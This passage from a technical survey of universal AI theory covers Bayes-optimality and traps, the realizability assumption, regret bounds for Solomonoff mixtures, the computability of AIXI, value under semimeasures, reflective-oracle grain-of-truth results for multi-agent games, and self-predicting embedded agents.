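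These examples are a strong argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal in a dangerous world. They are a weaker argument that Bayes-optimality is a sufficient goal, because the agent's caution comes entirely from its prior. If the agent had given the trap a probability of 0.001 when its true frequency was one half, it would have pulled the lever at once and still been Bayes-optimal. The universal prior does not generally protect against this error, because the probability it assigns to disaster depends on the choice of universal machine.

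The reply to Wei Dai was that the simplest version of "parenting" an artificial agent already includes a Bayes-optimal reasoner, which the parent helps. On this view, a mentor is a way to improve the prior. Kosoy similarly argues that people already know enough to avoid traps in any task they can perform, but that this knowledge is complex, partly intuitive and hard to write down, so a human in the loop may convey it better than a formal specification. Defenders of Bayes-optimality and defenders of mentors can therefore agree on how the agent should reason. They differ on whether a designer can state a prior good enough for the agent to act without a mentor from the first step.

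## The assumption that the true environment is in the class

The guarantees weaken as the prior weight w_μ on the true environment μ shrinks, and they no longer apply when it is zero. Most of the proofs divide by w_μ. The bound on prediction errors, ln(1/w_μ)/ε², becomes infinite as w_μ goes to zero. Value estimates converge on-policy because the true probability of any event is at most 1/w_μ times its probability under the mixture. Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies requires the updated weight of μ to stay above some positive number, which is impossible if it starts at zero. MERL and the optimistic agents don't use prior weights, but their proofs rely on the agent never eliminating μ, so μ must still be in the class.

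Suppose the class contains two coins with equal weight, one that lands heads with probability 3/4 and one with probability 1/4, but the actual coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the first coin by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After five more heads than tails, the odds are 243 to 1. The difference between the numbers of heads and tails never settles, so the predictor keeps shifting nearly all its weight from one false coin to the other. Its probability for heads continues to be off by about 0.25 at the great majority of steps, no matter how long it runs.

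Now let an agent with this mixture bet on each toss. A correct bet gives a reward of 1, a wrong one gives 0, and declining to bet gives 0.6. Whenever one side has come up more often, the mixture gives it a probability of at least 0.625 on the next toss, so the agent bets on it. The agent usually expects about 0.75 per step but earns 0.5 on average, and it never learns that declining is better. On-policy value convergence therefore fails even though the agent sees every toss, including those it doesn't bet on.

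AIXI would not make this mistake, because the universal class contains the fair coin. But the class is countable, so it leaves out most coins, namely those whose chance of heads is an uncomputable number.

### Regret on an arbitrary sequence

For pure prediction, there is a guarantee that does not assume any true distribution. Take any finite sequence x, whatever its source, and any predictor ν in the class. Dominance gives ξ(x) ≥ w_ν ν(x), and therefore

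log₂(1/ξ(x)) − log₂(1/ν(x)) = log₂(ν(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/w_ν).

The left side is the mixture's regret against ν, meaning the mixture's total log loss minus that of ν. With the usual prior, the right side is K(ν). If a predictor with a 100-bit program has an average log loss of 0.3 bits per symbol over a million symbols, the mixture's average is at most 0.3001 bits per symbol. The inequality is the same as in the realizable case, but ν no longer has to be the true environment, and an adversary may choose the sequence.

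In the example with two coins, the mixture loses at most 1 bit more than the better of the two. But each coin loses about 1.21 bits per toss when heads and tails are equally frequent, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin, so low regret doesn't ensure good predictions if every predictor in the class is poor. The universal class is much richer. Even if a coin's chance of heads is incomputable, some predictor in the class matches it to any given accuracy, and each extra binary digit of accuracy adds about one bit to the predictor's complexity. Roughly ten digits are enough for a million tosses, so the mixture's expected loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by about 10 bits plus smaller terms.

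Low regret does not guarantee that the probabilities converge. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that the mixture does not always converge to the correct symbols on sequences where some predictor in its class does. For any two universal mixtures of the Solomonoff kind, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree.

### What the learner already has

The regret bound depends on the universal machine, because K(ν) depends on it. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) accept that a learner must start with some preference, and ask which one is defensible.

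For example, a learner might need to predict an unknown function f whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, after seeing that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The function f(x) = x fits these values and gives f(0) = 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taken modulo 19, also fits and gives f(0) = 9. In all, 19^16 functions fit, evenly divided among the 19 possible values of f(0). Experience with earlier functions doesn't solve the problem, because learning which kinds of functions to expect is another learning problem with the same difficulty.

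They respond by preferring predictors that are accessible to the learner. They give the universal machine read access to a string q that contains everything the learner already has, such as stored files and a snapshot of the internet. A program that retrieves a large file from q can be very short, so a predictor built from existing software gets a high weight even if it would take millions of bits to write out.

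Write M^q for the mixture that this machine defines, and M^{p,q} for the mixture when the machine can also read the code p of a rival predictor. Up to a constant that depends only on the machine, the regret of M^q against the rival on data x is at most

log₂( M^{p,q}(x) / M^q(x) ).

This is the number of bits that access to p saves in predicting x, for a learner that already has q. The proof takes two steps. A machine that can read p can run the rival predictor, so M^p gives x at least a constant fraction of the rival's probability. Adding access to q can lower that probability by at most another constant factor, since a program can ignore q.

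The new bound can be far smaller than one based on the length of p. If p contains an endless string of random bits unrelated to the data, its complexity is infinite, but those bits barely help predict the data. A rival can therefore beat M^q by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that q lacks. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information.

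The theorem makes a poor choice of machine less harmful, because any programming language the learner has is already in q. The choice still matters because the constant remains, and a learner with almost nothing in q still depends on the choice. The theorem doesn't imply that any accessible predictor will do well.

### Two reasons for considering only computable hypotheses

Sterkenburg distinguishes two arguments for restricting the hypotheses to computable ones. The first is that the mixture is reliable, meaning it converges to the truth whenever the data comes from a computable distribution. This reliability is universal only if all of nature's data comes from such distributions, for example because every physical process is computable. Sterkenburg finds this claim hard to evaluate and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked that nature is not hampered by statisticians' computability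 restrictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, consider it a rather weak assumption that the true environment is in the class, because the class is so large.

The second argument concerns optimality. Whatever nature is like, people can only use prediction methods that a program can carry out. A predictor with bounded regret against all such methods would do well whenever any of them does. The mixture has this property, but it is not computable, so it is not a usable method.

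The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no cleverer construction can avoid this problem. For any computable predictor, a program can output at each step a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2, so the resulting sequence is computable. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step, while a predictor that uses that program loses nothing, so the regret grows without limit.

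Solomonoff and Leonid Levin's semimeasures only partly avoid this problem. The mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures is itself lower semicomputable, but predicting the next symbol requires dividing one of its probabilities by another, and the quotient is only limit computable. Sterkenburg adds that anyone who needs a forecast must stop the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

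Ebtekar and colleagues agree that the mixture is not a practical algorithm. They treat it as the optimum for a learner with unlimited computation, which real systems may roughly approximate. This is a reasonable use of the regret theorem, and Putnam's argument does not count against it. Sterkenburg's objection is stronger against the claim that Solomonoff solved the problem of induction, since a solution ought to be a method one can follow.

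### Why acting has no such fallback

The regret bound compares all predictors on the same sequence. But different policies produce different histories, so a single early action can make it impossible to catch up with another policy.

The heaven-and-hell example shows this with only two rival policies, "always take action 0" and "always take action 1". In each of the two environments, one of these policies earns a reward of 1 at every step. However an agent chooses its first action, it has at least a 1/2 chance of going to hell in one of the environments, so its expected regret over m steps there is at least m/2. By contrast, a mixture of two predictors with equal weights never has more than 1 bit of log-loss regret against either predictor.

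Part of the prediction guarantee holds even if the true environment is incomputable. Because the mixture treats actions as inputs, its log loss along the agent's own history exceeds that of any environment ν in the class by at most K(ν) bits. But this bound does not ensure that the agent's value estimates are correct, as the betting agent shows, and it does not cover actions the agent never takes. Acting well therefore depends on realizability, or some substitute for it, much more than predicting well does.

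### A world that contains AIXI

A world can fall outside AIXI's class simply because it contains another AIXI. Leike proves that no program computes AIXI, whatever the universal machine.

Suppose some program computed AIXI's actions. Then there would be a computable environment μ that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent takes the actions AIXI would take, and a reward of 1 at every step from the first departure on. AIXI gets no reward in μ, so by on-policy value convergence, its expected value must go to zero. But departing has value 1 in μ, and since μ is deterministic, μ's posterior weight never falls below w_μ. AIXI's expected value therefore never falls below w_μ, which is a contradiction.

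If one AIXI agent's actions affect what another sees, the second agent's environment is as hard to compute as those actions. That environment may then be outside the class of environments in AIXI's mixture, in which case none of the convergence theorems apply.

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts problems into levels by how incomputable they are. An ordinary program can solve problems at level 1, while problems at level 2 require an oracle that determines whether any given ordinary program halts. Level 2 problems are also called limit computable, because an ordinary program can solve them if it may keep revising its answer. Each higher level adds an oracle for the halting problem of programs one level down. Leike and Hutter think an ideal agent is useful as a guide to practice only if it is at level 2 or below, because ordinary programs cannot approximate anything higher.

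| Agent | Level for an exactly optimal action | Level for an action within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent for a known computable environment | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with Hutter's 2005 definition of value | 4 | 3 |
| BayesExp | 3 | 2 |

These levels are upper bounds. Ties make an exactly optimal action harder to find. In one of Leike's constructions, one action gives a reward of 1 forever, and another does equally well only if a certain program halts on every input. The agent breaks ties in favor of the second action, so anyone who knows its choice also knows whether the program always halts. Some problems of this kind can't be solved by any program that can only revise its answers.

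An ε-optimal agent avoids this problem. A program can keep improving its estimates of the actions' values and change its choice only when another action looks better by more than ε/2. Because the estimates converge, the program changes its choice only finitely often, and the final choice is within ε of the best. But on a badly chosen universal machine, even an agent with ε = 1/9 has to solve the halting problem, so ε-optimal AIXI is not computable in general.

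Leike and Hutter state that AIXI is not limit computable, but their proof covers only Hutter's 2005 definition of value with discounting, on a particular universal machine. For the definition of value used in the theorems above, they prove the same for some environments with missing probability. For AIXI itself, they prove only that finding an optimal action can be as hard as solving the halting problem, which does not rule out limit computability.

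A weakly asymptotically optimal policy can't be computable, so the lowest level it could be at is level 2. Leike's variant of BayesExp is at this level.

### Value when probability is missing

Hutter's 2005 definition is harder to compute because of how it handles semimeasures. It calculates the reward up to step m using only histories that last until step m, then lets m grow. In effect, the agent assumes that the environment will never end. Leike gives an example where one action yields a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another yields 0.01 and the environment continues with no further rewards. The first action is better, but the 2005 definition gives it a value of 0, so the agent takes the second. The definition used in the theorems above weights each reward by the probability that the agent receives it, so the agent takes the first.

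That definition still treats missing probability as death with no further reward, which can determine what the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment where action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the environment has a 1/2 chance of ending before the reward arrives. With a discount of γ_t = 2^−t, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3.

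Subtracting 1 from both rewards reverses the decision, because action 1 is now worth 0 and action 2 is worth 1/3. If the probabilities added up to 1, the subtraction would not affect the decision. Death counts as a reward of 0 throughout, so it was worse than any living reward before the subtraction but is now no worse than action 1. With negative rewards, an agent that interprets missing probability as death may even seek death.

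To treat the missing probability as ignorance instead, Wyeth and Hutter consider every way of distributing it over possible continuations and value a policy by the worst case. This value is a Choquet integral, a kind of expectation that allows the probabilities of separate outcomes to sum to less than 1. In the original example, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers that value to 1/3, and the agent prefers action 2 in both cases.

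If 0 is a possible reward and none is negative, the death interpretation and the Choquet version give the same value, so the usual theorems are unaffected. The Choquet version also allows any continuous utility function over histories in place of a sum of rewards. If a program can approximate the utility and the semimeasure from below, it can approximate the value from below too. With negative rewards, this is not always possible under the death interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

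### Several agents and the grain of truth

When several agents interact, each agent's environment includes the others. A Bayesian agent needs a grain of truth about the others' policies to be sure of learning to predict them, just as AIQI needs one about its own returns. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the problem of finding a large class of policies that also contains the best responses of agents who believe that the others' policies come from this class.

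Small classes can fail almost immediately. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each believes that the other shows the same side every round, and both start with heads. The second player expects heads again and switches to tails. The first player had given tails a probability of 0, so its posterior under Bayes' rule is undefined. The true environment is outside the class because each player reacts to the other, and the class contains only policies that ignore the other player's moves.

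The class of all computable policies fails too, because the best response to a mixture over that class is generally not computable. Sterkenburg notes that Putnam's argument can be repeated with oracles at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so moving up a level does not solve the problem.

The solution uses the same device as AIQI's guarantee, the reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A query to this oracle consists of a program, an input and a number p. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 on that input with a probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

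A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where random answers are allowed, so there is no contradiction. Ties between actions are also harmless, because either answer leads to an optimal action.

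Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this device in 2016 to construct a class with a grain of truth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) refines the solution. Its class contains every policy that a program with the oracle can carry out, including all computable ones. If the game is computable and all the other players use policies from the class, a program with the oracle can simulate the environment that the remaining player faces. The class also contains a mixture over its own members and a Bayes-optimal response to that mixture.

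Wyeth and colleagues prove two results about convergence to approximate Nash equilibria. If the players know the game and repeat it forever, Bayes-optimal players converge to such an equilibrium. The equilibrium can involve random play, as in matching pennies, although nothing requires a Bayesian player to randomize. The 2016 version did not fully prove this result. If the players don't know the game, a Bayes-optimal player might never try a better action, as in the two-button case, so the second proof has the players use Thompson sampling. The single-agent guarantee for Thompson sampling applies to each player, because the player's class now contains its true environment.

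Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approximate all these policies arbitrarily well, though it cannot determine when an approximation is good enough. The results also require every player to use the same oracle. Many games have several equilibria, and the oracle's random answers help select one, so players with different oracles could have incompatible expectations.

### Agents that predict themselves

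In all of these solutions, the agent treats its own policy as separate from the world. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by having the agent mix over "universes", each of which determines the probabilities of both the percepts and the agent's own actions. They again use reflective oracles to construct a class that contains all computable universes and satisfies realizability in this wider sense.

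Unlike AIXI, such an agent can learn about the world from its own choices. It may consider universes in which another agent runs similar code, and in those universes its own decision is evidence about what the other agent will do.

Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 0.6, and if both defect, each gets 0.2. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent always does better by defecting. But if the agent believes that the other will make the same choice as itself with probability p, its expected reward is 0.6p for cooperating and 1 − 0.8p for defecting, so cooperating is better when p is above about 0.71. Evidential decision theory treats an agent's own action as evidence in this way.

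Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always creates some dependence between the agent's policy and its environment. A universe with two copies of a 50-bit program takes little more than 50 bits to describe, while one with two unrelated 50-bit programs takes about 100. The prior therefore gives the first universe far more weight than the second. Whether this dependence is strong enough to produce cooperation varies by case.

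Their main convergence result is that agents whose classes contain the true universe come to play an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", where each agent's policy is within ε of the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. These beliefs correctly predict what actually happens but may be wrong about what would happen if an agent chose differently. For example, an agent could defect forever because it wrongly believes that cooperating would go unanswered, while correctly predicting everything that actually happens.
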